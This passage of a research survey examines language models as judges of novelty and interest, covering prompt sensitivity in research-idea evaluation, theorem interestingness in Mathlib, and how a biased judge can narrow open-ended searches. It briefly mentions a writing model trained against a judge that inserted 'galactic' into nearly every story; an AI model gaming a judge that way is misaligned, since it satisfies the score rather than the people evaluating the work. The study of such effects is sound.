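| GPT-5.1 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 | 59.7 |

GPT-5.4 chose the novel idea in 144 of the 154 pairs with the first prompt and 63 with the second. Its verdict changed between the two prompts on 86 pairs (55.8%). Mentioning reviewers cannot fully explain the difference, because the third prompt also mentions them and GPT-5.4 scored only 59.7% with it.

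In the mixed set, the novel idea always comes from an accepted paper and the other from a model. A judge could get every pair right by recognising which text came from a conference paper, and a prompt about a conference's reviewers may encourage it to look for that. To reduce differences in style, the researchers had Opus 4.6 rewrite every idea as a plan with a stated purpose and mechanism. GPT-5.4 then scored 90.3% with the first prompt and 22.1% with the second. Writing style is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two scores, but a judge can still recognise a rewritten plan's source from its content, for example from how specific the method is.

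The human-written pairs don't have this problem, and the swings there were smaller. Opus 4.6 dropped about 21 points and GPT-5.4 about 7 when the prompt changed from the first short version to the second. GPT-5.4's results varied less than Opus 4.6's on human-written ideas but far more on the mixed set, so testing a judge only on human papers could give false reassurance about how it will handle machine-generated ideas.

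The format of an idea can affect the verdict even when the prompt stays the same. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) raises the possibility that a judge gives contradictory ratings to the same idea in different words. Rewriting ideas as plans, with the reference prompt unchanged, lowered GPT-5.4's pointwise score on the mixed set from 70.5% to 62.4% but slightly raised its pairwise score.

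Researchers also use such judges to decide which of two idea generators is better. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, ideas from Opus 4.5 beat ideas from Sonnet 4.5 in 38% of pairs under the reference prompt and 67% under the first short prompt. Ties counted as no win, which may account for part of the difference. But a developer could have reached opposite conclusions about the generators by changing only the judge's prompt.

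### More literature and more reasoning

Access to related papers did not consistently make the judges more reliable. When the researchers gave each judge five relevant abstracts per idea, the largest gain was about 16 points, for Opus 4.5 on mixed pairs, but several scores barely changed and GPT-5.4's score on those pairs fell by about 5 points.

To see why adding abstracts could lead to wrong verdicts, the researchers read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had been right without the abstracts and wrong with them. Sometimes it found each part of a novel idea in a different paper and dismissed the combination as routine. It made the opposite mistake with a machine-generated proposal to model taste and smell alongside images and language. It called the proposal a broad combination of known components when it had no abstracts, but called it novel when it had them, noting that none of the five papers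 covered the whole proposal. The instructions in this test defined novelty in relation to the supplied papers, which probably encouraged such reasoning.

Unlimited search didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, had no search limit and used its highest reasoning setting, but reached a macro-F1 of 78% on the mixed set, 11 points behind Opus 4.6, at ten times the cost. However, the researchers excluded papers from roughly the last six months before the submission deadline so that the judge wouldn't find early copies of the papers under review. Reviewers could read that newer work, so search might help more in ordinary use.

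Reducing the models' reasoning effort from high to low usually had little effect and never lowered a score by more than 7 points. GPT-5.4's pointwise scores rose by about 6 points on both data sets.

### Purpose-built evaluators

The researchers also tested the AI Scientist's novelty check and the Idea Novelty Checker, which retrieves and ranks papers before giving a verdict. Both systems were built specifically to judge novelty, but they scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

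The AI Scientist's check also depended heavily on the model running it. Its published F1 scores imply that it approved 223 of the 299 human-written ideas with Opus 4.6 but only 37 with GPT-5.4. A laboratory that changed only the model could go from testing three-quarters of its ideas to testing an eighth.

ClaimNov, a newer evaluator from Liu and colleagues, did better on their own tests. It splits a proposal into a few claims, finds similar claims in earlier papers and rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. Sonnet 4.6 then reads the matches and gives a verdict. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers but only 1.5% of the later-realised ideas, though the difference between it and CoI-Agent's simpler check was not statistically significant. When Liu and colleagues changed the rule so that one covered central claim was enough to reject a proposal, ClaimNov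 rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas.

ClaimNov's success is consistent with the poor results of the other two evaluators, because its main tests measured whether it could recognise copies. Liu and colleagues also ran it on 160 proposals based on conference submissions in which a reviewer had called at least one contribution already established. It rejected 3% of the proposals based on accepted papers and 3% of those based on rejected papers. ClaimNov therefore seems useful for avoiding duplicated work, but there is little evidence that it can identify ideas that are technically new yet routine.

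### Could the labels be wrong?

No reviewer assessed the machine-generated ideas in the mixed set. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* assumes that each was less novel than the highly rated human idea it was paired with. To test this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were machine-written, and chose the human idea every time. Opus 4.6 had failed to pick the human idea in 25 of those pairs, so they were the most likely to expose a false assumption. However, only one person judged the pairs, and only five came from the much larger group in which Opus 4.6 had agreed with the label. The assumption is plausible, especially since experts in the earlier study also tended to prefer research questions from published papers, but 30 pairs cannot establish it for the whole set.

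Another concern is that Opus 4.6 both extracted the novelty labels and competed as a judge. Extraction only required it to find what reviewers had written, and a doctoral student who checked 50 passages without seeing its labels agreed with it on 47. Opus 4.6 also scored slightly below all three GPT models on human-written pairs, where a bias in the extraction should have helped it. A more serious limitation is that the novel papers had high ratings overall and the others had low ones, so a judge could score well by recognising good papers rather than novel ones.

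These doubts affect the accuracy scores more than they affect the evidence of instability. If GPT-5.4 picks idea A with one prompt and idea B with another, one of the verdicts is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. Its verdicts differed between the first two short prompts on 86 pairs. At most 19 of these involved a tie, so it reversed its choice on at least 67. The two prompts therefore produced at least 67 errors between them, whatever the correct labels are.

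This argument treats the two prompts as the same question, though strictly they differ, since reviewers might have praised A even if B is more novel. But a designer who wants to keep the more novel idea from each pair could reasonably use either prompt, and the choice would change which idea is kept in at least 67 of the 154 pairs.

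## Theorems: model judgements against what mathematicians single out

It is easier to test a judge on theorems than on research ideas, because an idea has no fixed wording and nobody knows its worth until someone carries it out. A theorem has an exact statement, and its proof shows which earlier results it depends on. In a formal library, a program can read the statement and these dependencies directly. A computer has also checked every proof there, so a judge can't score well just by spotting false theorems.

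Mathematicians also leave a record of their preferences. They state some results in the introduction to a paper, name others and leave most as unnamed lemmas. Researchers can compare a model's judgements with these choices, which mathematicians made for their own purposes, instead of collecting ratings for a study.

Programs that explore mathematics judged what is interesting long before language models existed. AM, a program from the 1970s, relied on 243 hand-written rules (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, 2025). Newer systems often use a language model instead. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), a model rates each conjecture's interest from 1 ("few would care") to 3, and separately rates its ambition and the need for new methods.

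### Three records of choice

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared model judges with mathematicians' choices in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean. The study covers 237,115 hand-written theorems and uses three labels:

- **Marked:** the contributors who wrote a file list the theorem among its main results (3,205 theorems).
- **Listed:** the theorem appears on one of four lists kept with the library, which include 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
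- **Named:** the note attached to the theorem calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

The labels hardly overlap. For any two labels, only 3% to 10% of the theorems with at least one of the two have both.

Gangloff then tried to predict each label from 15 features that a program can compute once a theorem has a proof. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. Others measure how many subfields the proof draws on and how far the theorem's embedding lies from those of earlier results. A statistical model learned a weight for each feature from some files, then ranked the theorems in other files.

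The main judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as a check. Gangloff hid the theorems' names and asked the models to rate how interesting each result is, meaning how significant or central working mathematicians would consider it, from 0 for "a routine technical lemma" to 9 for "a famous landmark theorem". He then averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. The resulting fractional scores avoid most of the ties that hampered the judges in Bao's survey of scientists.

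The scores below are AUROCs within each subfield, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Basis of the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Qwen judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
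| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features predicted all three labels better than the judge did, but they were fitted to those labels, while the judge had only its prompt. Combining the two worked best, so each must contain information that the other lacks.

No single formula did as well as the full set of features. *Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes measuring a theorem's interest by how much a short statement compresses, for example an enormous proof. It finds that one entry in Mathlib would run to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols if every definition were written out. Gangloff's closest measures are the ratio of proof to statement and the size of the proof with all its dependencies written out. The second scored between 0.711 and 0.723 on the three labels, so compression partly predicts what mathematicians choose.

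For theorems, adding later use to the other features improved the scores by at most 0.003, so a search would not have to wait to see which theorems prove useful. For definitions, later use was a better predictor (0.677) of which ones contributors marked as main than the features available at the start (0.609), and the judge did little better than chance (0.549). A search that invents concepts as well as theorems might therefore have to keep new definitions provisionally until it has tried to use them.

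### Seeing the proof, and knowing the canon

A judge that reads only the statement is at a disadvantage when compared with features of the proof, so Gangloff gave Qwen the full proofs of about 24,000 theorems. This raised its scores by 0.03 to 0.05. All the figures below are for this smaller set, so they are not directly comparable with those in the first table.

| Basis of the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
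|---|---|---|---|
| All features known once proved | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.812 |
| Qwen judge, statement and proof | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.794 |
| Features and judge together | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.835 |

The judge was now ahead on the curated lists by 0.045 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.091). The differences on marked and named results were too small to distinguish from chance.

Gangloff considered whether the judge's lead comes only from memorizing famous statements. If so, the lead should be largest on lists of landmark theorems and disappear on the undergraduate curriculum, and the judge should also lead on named results. Instead, the lead was about the same on every list, and the judge did not lead on named results. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, the body of results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. No measurement of a statement or its proof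 can supply this knowledge, because it is about the mathematical community.

Knowing the canon is hard to distinguish from remembering famous statements. Undergraduate theorems appear in many textbooks, so a judge that merely recognised familiar statements should do well on them too. The named results are also a mixed group, since the program that found them sometimes picked up phrases such as "Key technical lemma". The prompt may have contributed to the judge's advantage on the lists, because a scale that ends at "a famous landmark theorem" partly measures fame. Whether the judge knows the canon or remembers famous statements, its advantage comes from what people have already written about a theorem.

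A test on Mathlib's history fits this account. Gangloff took the lists from four earlier dates and tried to predict which theorems curators would add later. The judge's AUROC was between 0.845 and 0.891, and the features' was between 0.802 and 0.853. But most of the additions, such as Roth's theorem, were classics long before anyone formalised them.

### Searching outside the canon

An open-ended search looks for theorems that nobody has taught or listed yet, so it seems the judge would lose the advantage it had on curated lists. It might even do harm by ranking a result that resembles a textbook classic above an unfamiliar one of equal worth. A search that kept the highest-scoring results and built on them would then drift back towards known mathematics. These are inferences, because Gangloff ranked existing theorems and did not run a search.

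Another of Gangloff's experiments counts against the most pessimistic version. It tested whether a judge could distinguish the results that authors stated in their introductions from the other results in the same paper, using 1,418 mathematics papers posted after the models were released. The judge's AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018, so it was not relying on having read the papers. The features scored only 0.590, partly because an ordinary paper leaves most of its dependencies implicit. The judge can therefore recognise the main point of a paper it has never seen. The experiment did not test whether the judge can tell if a paper is worth writing, because the human authors had already decided that.

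A search also produces many near-copies of the same theorem. To imitate this, Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, such as special cases and weaker statements, and kept those that another model could prove. With trivial rewordings removed, the judge ranked the original above all its variants in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. The features did so in 62%, but only because some of them measured how well a statement fitted the preceding text in the file, which people had written to lead up to the original. With the trivial rewordings included, the remaining features ranked the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice, and this small gain came from recognising how the model had built its variants.

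### Shared and individual taste

The three labels come from different groups of people, so Gangloff could also measure how far their preferences coincide. One set of feature weights was fitted to all three labels together, with a small adjustment for each. The shared part of a group's preference is then

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5)

This is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, for marked results, 99% for listed results and 98% for named ones. The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields.

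These percentages somewhat overstate the overlap, because the shared weights had already been fitted to the label they were predicting. Gangloff also trained on one label and tested on another, and applying the same formula to those results gives 73% to 95%, still a large overlap. The percentages also cover only what the features measure. If two mathematicians disagree about which proof is beautiful, and no feature measures beauty, the percentages will not reflect that disagreement.

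The remaining differences were mostly between ways of singling out theorems. Contributors who marked main results favoured theorems unlike earlier ones, while curated lists tended to include theorems at the end of long chains of dependencies. Mathematicians in different subfields showed no distinct preferences, and weights fitted to one subfield predicted the choices made there slightly worse than weights fitted to all of them. But weights fitted to a single subfield are noisier because they rely on less data, so small differences between, say, algebraists and probabilists could have gone unnoticed.

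Individual authors did differ. Gangloff split the papers of each of 500 prolific authors in half and estimated from each half how the author's choices departed from the common pattern. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors. Adjusting for an author's taste improved predictions by only 0.008, so individual taste, measured this way, is real but small. A search could start from shared weights and lose little by not adjusting for individual taste, at least when it ranks finished theorems.

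### Does being singled out mean being interesting?

The study assumes that the more interesting a theorem is to a group, the more likely the group is to single it out. Gangloff lists several ways this can fail. A well-known author's theorem attracts more attention than an equally good one by an unknown author. Curricula include results that are easy to teach, and many papers cite a dull lemma because their proofs need it.

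Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different labels, so a pattern that appears in all of them probably has another source. But all three groups could still share a bias. For example, people may single out results that took a lot of work, which would also produce a preference for long proofs and deep chains, although Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

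Results from another library, Metamath, show that the assumption fails for some labels. Mathlib's shared weights predicted which Metamath theorems were on the list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath (0.769 against 0.778). But they ranked theorems with names such as "Commutative law" below unnamed ones (AUROC 0.416). People presumably name such laws because they refer to them constantly. The labels are still a better standard than the list OMNI's designers wrote for their own experiment, because mathematicians made these choices independently of the study.

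Another limitation is that both judges are small models from 2024. Gangloff notes that in 2026 Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely autonomously, so the judges' scores probably understate what a current model could do. But a stronger model may also know the canon better, which could raise its score on curated lists without making it a better judge of unfamiliar results.

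### Asking people directly

Asking for ratings avoids having to interpret what a selection means. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems. The researchers compared average ratings using R², the square of the correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match. For interest, R² between a model and the human group ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the model. It was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group.

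The researchers compared the models with the whole group's average, which is easier to match than the average of half the group, so the best model's result does not mean that it outperformed people. With the usual correction for this difference, a perfect judge would score about 0.92. All of these figures are imprecise because there were so few problems.

Models differed from people in two ways that the averages don't show. For a typical participant, the R² between interest and difficulty ratings was 0.47, so people often found hard problems dull or easy ones appealing. For the models trained to reason at length before answering, it was at least 0.90. A search that relied on such a model might collect hard problems that people don't find interesting. Most models also varied much less than people in how they weighed reasons for finding a problem interesting. When Mishra and colleagues asked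 each model 50 times how important a given reason was, most models gave only one or two of the four possible answers, while 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad used the full range.

Models agreed with people much less on problems that models had written. The best judge's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34 (an R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. The human-written set included the deliberately dull question "What is 28 + 13?", and such an easy case can raise agreement. But open-ended search requires judging machine-written problems, and the models that agreed best with people on human-written problems were not reliably the best on machine-written ones.

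Surveys can also ask experts for their reasons. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) sets out a survey in which experts name interesting theorems and choose at least five adjectives to explain each choice. Quaresma and Graziani's expert survey on geometry, published in 2026 and summarised by Gangloff, identified six dimensions of interest: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Dependency chains may capture some of the conceptual depth, and knowledge of the canon may capture some of the historical relevance, but none of Gangloff's features obviously corresponds to aesthetic value. Gangloff mentions no model ratings in the summary, so the survey describes the human standard more fully but does not test model judges against it.

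### Learning a measure by rediscovery

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a language model to write the measure of interest rather than to judge results directly. Their system starts from a few definitions, such as zero, one and addition, and builds new definitions and conjectures by fixed rules. A short program scores each definition or statement for interest, and the system uses the scores to choose what to build on next. GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rewrites the scoring program, and the search keeps the versions that lead to the most rediscoveries. The targets for rediscovery were 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook, and 67 from the theory of finite fields.

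The table gives the average number of targets that the system rediscovered in runs of 60 seconds.

| Source of the measure | From zero and "next number" | From basic arithmetic | Finite fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Hand-written rule favouring simple constructions | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
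| Repeated rewriting (FunSearch) | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| Rewriting with a library of reusable parts (EvoAbstract) | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

A typical program that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt did worse than the simple hand-written rule. GPT-4o's programs often gave high scores to early concepts that led to nothing useful. Repeatedly testing and rewriting the programs more than doubled the number of rediscoveries in two of the three settings. The library of reusable parts, the researchers' main addition, made no consistent difference. GPT-4o wrote the scoring programs and never judged a theorem itself, so its poor result is little evidence of how well it would judge one.

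Gangloff describes this measure as learned independently of what people select, but only textbook entries earned a reward. It therefore shares the curated lists' limitation, since success means reaching mathematics that people already value. Even the best programs found about 24 of the 180 targets. Some of them overrated the concept of equality, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

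## How a judge's bias can steer a search and redefine open-endedness

Models that judge pictures, stories, research ideas and theorems all differ to some degree from humans in what they choose. In a search, even a small difference can have a large effect, because each round starts from what the judge kept in the last one, and the judge then applies the same preference again.

### How a small bias grows

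Suppose a search produces equal numbers of familiar artifacts, which resemble things common in the judge's training data, and unfamiliar ones. The true quality of every artifact comes from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores each artifact at its true quality, but adds 0.5 if the artifact is familiar. The top-scoring 10% survive and produce the next round's artifacts, which are always the same kind as their parent.

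Write p for the share of familiar artifacts and Q(x) for the probability that a draw from the distribution exceeds x. The cutoff score c is the solution of

p · Q(c − 0.5) + (1 − p) · Q(c) = 0.10

and the familiar share in the next round is

p′ = p · Q(c − 0.5) / 0.10

When p is 0.5, the cutoff is 1.57, and 5.8% of unfamiliar artifacts have the true quality to reach it. Familiar artifacts need a true quality of only 1.07 to survive, and 14.2% have it. The familiar share therefore rises from 50% to 71% after one round, 86% after two and 94% after three.

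The usual checks would probably miss a bias like this. In the first round, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.97, and no model in the studies of stories, research ideas and theorems agreed with people that closely. The quality of the survivors hardly suffers either. It averages 1.70 in the first round, compared with 1.75 under an unbiased judge, and the gap closes as familiar artifacts take over and compete mostly with one another. But the search loses variety. In the first round alone, it discards 42% of the unfamiliar artifacts that belong in the true top tenth.

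The calculation assumes that the judge's preference never changes, that quality does not build up from round to round, and that the population is large enough for chance to average out. It also assumes that offspring are always the same kind as their parents. If one in ten is not, unfamiliar artifacts no longer die out, but familiar ones still level off at about 85% of each new round. A judge that compares candidates with the archive might also score an artifact lower when the archive already holds many similar ones, which would counteract the bias.

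The design of the search makes a difference too. The table gives the familiar share under the original rules and four variations.

| Version of the search | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biased judge | 71% | 86% | 94% |
| Same judge, with random error as large as the spread in true quality | 65% | 78% | 87% |
| Scores averaged with those of an unbiased judge | 61% | 71% | 79% |
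| Scores averaged with those of a judge that has the same bias | 71% | 86% | 94% |
| Half the places reserved for each kind | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Random error slows the takeover because it weakens all selection, including selection for quality. The survivors' average quality in the first round drops from 1.70 to 1.22, which is a serious drawback to using noise as a remedy. A second judge helps only to the extent that its bias differs from the first one's. Judges from two companies both favoured machine-written research questions, so a second model may well share the first one's bias.

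Reserved places work best, but the designer has to know which kinds the judge favours. If a grid sorts stories by genre, a favoured style can still take over every cell at the rate in the first row.

### From what a search finds to what researchers mean

Both the arithmetic and several experiments support the claim that a biased judge changes what a search finds. In one experiment, a writing model trained against a judge put the word "galactic" into almost every story. Researchers can test the claim for a new system by running the same search with different judges and comparing the archives.

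A measure built on the same judge can also hide the change. In the calculation, the judge's average score for the survivors rises from 2.06 to 2.15 to 2.21, so the run seems to improve as it narrows. If an unbiased judge had chosen the survivors, the biased judge would have given them an average of about 2.0, ranking the better and more varied collection below the narrower one. ANNECS-OMNI and the caption-based coverage of Gemini's Picbreeder archives are both vulnerable to this problem. An independent measure, such as blind human ratings, can expose it.

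The most ambitious claim is that if a field adopts such a measure, its researchers may come to use "open-ended" to mean whatever the judge rewards. This does not follow from the other claims, since people can use a flawed measure for years while remembering what it was supposed to measure. Evidence for it would have to come from how researchers use the word, which projects they fund or abandon, and whether they still notice when a high-scoring system seems dull.

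### When a measure changes its target

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. Kalaitzidis first observes that any benchmark contains a theory of the ability it tests, because its designers must decide what counts as evidence. Researchers then assume that a good score shows the ability. They build systems to raise the score, and the successes make the benchmark look like a sensible definition of the ability. Other ideas about the ability, which the benchmark cannot register, gradually drop out of the field. Kalaitzidis calls the result a "structural ceiling", a limit on what a field can achieve or even recognise as an achievement.

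A score could change what researchers mean by "open-ended" without anyone cheating or deciding to change the definition. Suppose a laboratory publishes a score based on an image model. Other groups report the same score so that readers can compare results, and reviewers begin to expect it. A student whose simulation produces something strange but scores badly moves on to another project. Newcomers learn the word "open-ended" from papers that always use it alongside the score.

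Goodhart's law applies when a measure stops tracking a fixed target, but in the process Kalaitzidis describes, the target changes too. When novelty search sent robots wandering outside the maze, the target was still the exit, and anyone could check that few robots had reached it. If researchers had come to regard wandering outside the walls as what they had wanted all along, there would have been no failure left to detect.

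The idea has a precedent in the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effects", in which classifications help bring about the things they describe. Hacking was mainly interested in classifications of people, who can react to a label. A simulated creature does not know its score, so here the loop has to depend on researchers reacting to the scores when they choose what to build next.

A new way of judging something can change a term's meaning without making it less useful. People once judged temperature by touch, but they now trust a thermometer over touch when metal feels colder than wood in the same room. They have good reason to, because thermometers built on different principles give matching readings, and those readings fit laws that predict other things. Model judges do not yet have that kind of support. GPT-5.4's judgments of research ideas depended on the wording of the question, and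 ASAL's open-endedness score showed no relation to self-replication in the census of Life-like rules.

The worked example in *The Evaluation Trap* is about autonomous learning. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed in 2026 that AI systems should keep learning from the world after deployment. Their suggested tests included how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of speech it needs to acquire language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both through conventional training, without the continuous feedback from its surroundings that the proposal's theory calls for. A better test would be to cut off that feedback and check whether learning suffers.

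The example shows a mismatch between one proposal's aims and its tests, but it does not show that a field's concept changed over time, which would take historical evidence. Kalaitzidis would ask of any benchmark whether a system without the ability could still pass, and the same question applies to tests of open-endedness. A system that is not open-ended can score well on ASAL's formula, as the slide show example illustrates.

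### Has the meaning changed?

Nobody seems to have measured how often open-endedness papers rest their main result on a model's scores, or whether this has changed what the term means. The nearest count covers research on text generation. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers, then analysed the 3,334 on tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarisation. Fewer than 1% of papers from before 2023 used a language model as a judge, compared with 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the study period. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a model judge against human judgments. If that is a share of all the year's papers, about a third of those with a model judge did so.

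These figures depend on models reading papers correctly, but researchers who annotated 110 of the papers agreed with the models 95% of the time on whether a paper used a model judge. The figures show how quickly a field can adopt such judges, but are weaker evidence of whether the judges change what its criteria mean. In research on dialogue, evaluations by models emphasized qualities such as helpfulness and lack of toxicity, while asking whether a conversation was engaging was more characteristic of human evaluations. The use of model judges may have influenced what researchers count as a good conversation, but commercial chatbots spread in the same years and could have changed the criteria regardless of who did the judging.

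There are only isolated signs of this redefinition within open-endedness research. Baid and colleagues adapted ASAL's formula for Lenia, called the result an "open-endedness score", and wrote that a higher value "reflects more open-ended behaviour". The score leaves out learnability, so a reader who met the term "open-endedness" only in papers like this could easily take it to mean visual novelty.

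Earle and colleagues, by contrast, did not conclude that Gemini's archives were as good as the human one just because they matched it on some measures. They still had a concept of open-endedness independent of the scores, and a human archive to compare against. In a domain without such an archive, a faulty measure would be harder to notice.

### In defence of model judges

If open-endedness depends on the observer, a model may be as legitimate an observer as a person. Hughes and colleagues allow any observer so that their definition can cover biological evolution and systems that exceed human abilities. They give the example of someone who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles. The sequence is open-ended for that reader until their memory runs out. Once they forget what a derivative is, having read about it no longer helps with the article on the chain rule, and the sequence stops being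 learnable. The same sequence could stay open-ended for longer for a model with a larger memory. On this view, a simulation can be open-ended for CLIP but not for people without either judgment being wrong.

That is a good answer to anyone who treats every disagreement with people as a defect, but a researcher who relies on it can claim only that the system is open-ended for a particular model. Zhang and colleagues wrote about human notions of interestingness, and the ASAL paper refers to "human-aligned" measurements. These claims treat people as the observer, so they need evidence from people. Hughes and colleagues themselves consider human observers the most important, partly for safety, because an AI system might still find its own output learnable after people could no longer follow it.

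Their definition also requires that the observer not intervene in the system. A judge that decides what enters the archive does intervene, so it is part of the system and cannot be the observer that certifies it as open-ended. The observer must also make predictions that improve with experience. CLIP's distances and GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts involve no such predictions, so they cover at most the novelty half of the definition.

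Another defence of model judges is that human juries are narrow too. One enthusiast published about a third of Picbreeder's early archive, and OMNI's designers wrote their own list of interesting tasks. In the calculation above, a person with the same preference as the model would produce the same figures. But a model's bias can spread more widely. A person's quirks affect the searches that person judges, and someone else's may offset them. If dozens of laboratories use the same few models, all their searches will be biased in the same direction, and comparing their results will not reveal it. How much this matters depends on how varied people's tastes are. Mathematicians in different subfields showed no distinct preferences in their choice of theorems, so a larger human jury would not always be more diverse.

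The strongest practical defence of model judges is that hand-written measures were often worse. Measuring the distance between end points led robots to leave the maze, and comparing pixels gave poorer collections of simulations than comparing CLIP embeddings. Model judges have also produced benefits that do not depend on their own scores. For example, OMNI's agent learned more tasks in total. But the census of self-replication showed that formulas were not always worse. Anyone can also read a formula and work out how to fool it, whereas nobody could have predicted from a language model's weights that a story judge would reward "galactic".

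### Can any fixed measure keep up?

Stepney and Hickinbotham's *What is a Parasite?* describes an open-ended system as one that shows continual novelty and eventually moves outside any model its observers have built. If so, a measure that works at the start of a run may be the wrong one by the end, whether it is a formula or a foundation model.

*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) explains the reasoning with three levels of novelty from earlier research by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues. Variation is a new instance of a type already in the observer's model. Innovation adds a new type or relationship, so the observer has to revise the model. Transformation introduces a concept that the observer lacked when writing the model. For a system that designs propeller aircraft, a longer wing would be variation and the first jet engine an innovation. A swarm of small craft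 that can fly only together might count as a transformation, because the individual aircraft would no longer be the obvious thing to describe.

On this definition, a system is open-ended only if it can continually produce innovations and transformations, not just endless variation. Stepney concludes that tools for analysing such systems must themselves be open-ended, or they will lose track of the changes. Whatever drives the search must also be open-ended, because a fixed pressure makes adaptation converge.

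Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, summarise a study that puts this into practice. It examines Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which the molecules are small programs and parasites set off an arms race. The analysis began with general measures of evolutionary activity, which can apply to many systems, then moved to measures designed for the particular innovations that had appeared. On this view, measurement can still be useful, but one measure chosen in advance will not be enough.

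Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree. They hold that researchers can and should quantify open-endedness. Much of the dispute is about what has to stay fixed. In their definition, the observer's predictions can change with experience, but the error measure cannot. If the system later develops in a way that this measure doesn't capture, the observer will miss it. Revising the measure would reveal the development, but it would also let the observer pick whatever features made the system look good.

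Foundation models only partly solve this problem. A language model can describe a swarm in words that no formula's author anticipated, which is an advantage over counting end points in a maze. But its weights and instructions usually stay the same during a run, so it may still undervalue unfamiliar kinds of results, as the theorem judge's reliance on the canon suggests.

A model could write new measures as the search proceeds, much as Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback suggests that one could propose new axes for a grid. Scores from different stages would then not be comparable, because a rise could come from the new measure instead of the artifacts. Rescoring the whole archive whenever the measure changed would make the scores comparable again, but it would not show whether the new measure was better. If the judge wrote the new measure, the judge's bias could affect it.

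### Keeping the judge out of the search

*TerraLingua* (2026), from researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world in which the judge has no influence on events. Twenty agents, each run by a language model, start on a 50-by-50 grid. They must find food, can reproduce, and die after at most 100 time steps. They can leave written notes, which other agents can read, revise or destroy. The notes remain after their authors die, so later generations can build on them.

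The judge, called the AI Anthropologist, reads the logs afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates each note's novelty from 0 to 5 relative to all earlier notes in the run, and the program averages five ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 identifies which earlier notes influenced each new one. The agents never receive the ratings, so they cannot learn to write notes that the judge rates highly, and their survival depends on food rather than novelty.

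The researchers compared eight versions of this world using several measures, and novelty ratings alone would have been misleading. In a version with plentiful food and longer memory, 1.06% of the notes had a novelty rating above 4.2, compared with 0.21% in the main version. But the longest lines of descent in the easier world averaged 102 steps, compared with 175 in the main version, and its notes were less complex according to a set of formulas. The researchers concluded that much of the additional novelty was noise rather than culture that accumulates.

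Even an observer that never intervenes can be wrong. Sonnet gave 5 out of 5 to a first note that read "Hello, I'm alive!" only because nothing preceded it, and the researchers acknowledge that the Anthropologist can misclassify events. The agents and their observer are also language models trained on much the same human writing. The observer readily recognises an agent's "Collaboration Wiki" as an institution, but it might not recognise a form of organisation with no human counterpart, particularly because the researchers fixed its list of behaviours after some exploratory runs. Its free-text summaries leave more room for behaviour the researchers didn't expect.

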